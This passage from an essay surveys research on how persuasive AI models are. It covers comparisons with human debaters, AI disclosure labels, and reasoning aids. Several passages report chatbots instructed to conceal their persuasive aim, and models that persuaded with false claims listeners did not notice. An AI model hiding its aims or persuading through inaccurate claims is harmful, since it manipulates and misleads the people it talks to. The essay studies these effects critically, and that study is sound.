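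The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models only tied with the coached debaters.

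In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might do better against a model than the debaters did.

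Conviction appears to have played little part. The debaters voted for the positions they expected to argue most persuasively, which weren't necessarily the ones they believed, and the models argued for whatever the researchers assigned. The models used fewer boosters (words that express certainty) and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce the models' lead.

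### Does it help to know who is talking?

The larger and more recent experiments mostly find that telling readers an AI wrote a text doesn't make it less persuasive. We might expect readers to be harder to persuade when they know there is no human mind behind a text, if that mind is what they engage with. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, reports that people often received text more sceptically when it carried an AI label. In one of the recent experiments, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw one believed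 it.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) distinguished between knowing that a chatbot is an AI and knowing what it is trying to do. They had 1,500 British adults chat with the same persuasive chatbot, which presented itself as campaign outreach. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the text came from an AI, and a third saw both the notice and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

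Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, by 13.1 with the AI notice and by only 6.3 when people saw the instructions. The notice may have failed because at least 98 per cent of each group already knew they had been talking to a chatbot. People who saw the instructions silently argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured heavier penalties for the campaign.

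*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a different result for conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model then argued against it. Their belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, and by 9.1 points when the researchers announced beforehand that the AI would try to change people's minds. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points or more, so the announcement may have had a moderate effect.

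Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result may also differ because of what people learned about the chatbot. A warning that a chatbot will challenge your belief is less damning than a copy of its instructions to conceal what it is doing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which of the three put people off.

Other studies varied what people thought of the speaker. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with a model still reduce these beliefs when people think the model is human. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model persuades people less when they think it has a political bias. People who suspect that a model takes sides are, in a sense, crediting it with a point of view, and they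 trust it less as a result, so seeming to have no view can help a persuader.

In these experiments, learning that no human held the view did little to protect people from being persuaded, whereas learning about a hidden purpose sometimes protected them. This may suggest that readers don't make the allowances that TsviBT's essay recommends. It doesn't refute the essay, which says how people *should* treat such text.

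### Persuading someone is not the same as arguing

The experiments in which a model outperformed world champions at changing minds measured the effect on listeners, so they don't settle whether models argue. People also change their minds because of a photograph, a smell of burning or a friend's silence, and none of these is an argument. A barrister who loses a case has still argued it, so a failure to persuade doesn't show that nobody argued.

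Convincing someone in van Eemeren and Grootendorst's sense takes reasons, and Costello and colleagues' results suggest that reasons caused much of the drop in belief. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or logical argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people rather than persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. In a second experiment, a single message written for the individual had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a whole conversation.

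Hackenburg and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Across their experiments, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Each claim may have counted as a further reason, or a longer list may have been more likely to include one that mattered to the listener. Listeners may also have taken the length of the list as a sign that the case was strong, and hardly considered the reasons at all. These results can't distinguish between the three explanations.

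Even if every listener had weighed every reason, the results would show only that the text worked as an argument for them. The text of a leaflet can do that too, and we don't think the paper it is printed on has argued. To find out whether the model argued, we would still have to look at how it produced the text and how it would have responded to an objection.

### Parrots that ask questions

Some researchers deny that models argue but want them to help people argue. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) say we shouldn't treat models as arguers who share common ground with us, because if models construct meaning at all, they do it very differently. They also say models inherently commit the fallacy of appeal to popularity, since they repeat ideas common in their training data. This accusation judges the text by its origin. The essay against the charge makes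 a familiar complaint about flat fees, but it doesn't present that familiarity as a reason to believe the complaint.

Their example of unhelpful behaviour is more convincing. Posing as a child, they asked ChatGPT how to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. It gave them a strategy and offered to write the speech, but didn't ask how old the child was, why the old phone wasn't good enough or what the parents might say.

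Musi and colleagues propose "reasonable parrots" that would follow three principles. Their contributions should be relevant to the user's situation, they should back up their claims with evidence, and they should keep the discussion open. The trial version gives one model four roles:

- The Socratic Parrot questions the user's starting points.
- The Cynical Parrot attacks the user's position and reasons.
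- The Eclectic Parrot suggests other ways of looking at the matter.
- The Aristotelian Parrot points out weak reasoning and fallacies.

The child in the trial says that all her friends have new phones. In Claude 3.7's version, the Aristotelian Parrot calls this an appeal to popularity and asks what a newer phone would do for her education or safety. Llama 3.1 used only two of the parrots. Musi and colleagues presented a few such dialogues as illustrations but didn't test whether the parrots improve anyone's thinking. A real user might find the parrots tiresome, and de Wynter and Yuan's opponents may have felt the same about GPT-4 Turbo before the researchers limited its questions.

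Dividing the work among roles deals well with inconsistency. Nobody expects the Cynical Parrot and the Eclectic Parrot to agree, so the user won't mistake either for a single adviser with a settled opinion. The claim that the parrots don't argue at all is harder to accept. When the Cynical Parrot objects that wanting to fit in isn't a need, it gives a reason against the child's case, and the principle about evidence requires it to support what it says. Still, the objection is just as useful to the child for practicing what she'll say to her parents, whether or not anybody holds it.

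### If there is a good case for everything

According to The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*, the journalist Joe Weisenthal wrote that models' ability to argue for almost any position had left him cynical about human debate. He now thinks it is almost always "a game wholly sealed inside language itself without tether to the world".

The magazine replies that people who argue in public are mainly addressing a silent audience. Debaters try to convince the judge and don't expect their opponents to give in. A model can produce a plausible case on its own, but in a debate that case has to survive the best reply. The magazine concedes that good writing is no longer a sign of good thinking. It predicts that once everyone's arguments sound good, the audience will pay more attention to their substance.

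A reader of the magazine doubts this. He says current models are mediocre at rigorous analysis but very good at writing smooth prose that seems coherent. Skilled writers have always been able to hide flaws this way, but there were few of them. Now that everyone can do it, he finds it harder to say where an argument goes wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about inaccurate claims supports his side, although their listeners heard only one persuader, with no opponent to point out mistakes.

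Weisenthal's conclusion doesn't follow from what models can do. Both congestion essays can be cogent because there are real considerations on both sides. Drivers delay each other, and a flat fee falls hardest on people with low wages. A resident who reads both essays knows more about the charge than one who reads neither, even if she finds the decision harder. The essays also make claims about buses and shops that could turn out to be false, which connects them fairly strongly to facts about the world.

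In Costello and colleagues' experiment, a model lost about two-thirds of its persuasive effect when it argued without facts. If debate were only a matter of language, a fluent model should have persuaded people about as well without facts as with them. People evidently want facts, even if they often can't tell true ones from false ones during a conversation. An opponent who checks the figures can help them, if they hear the reply.
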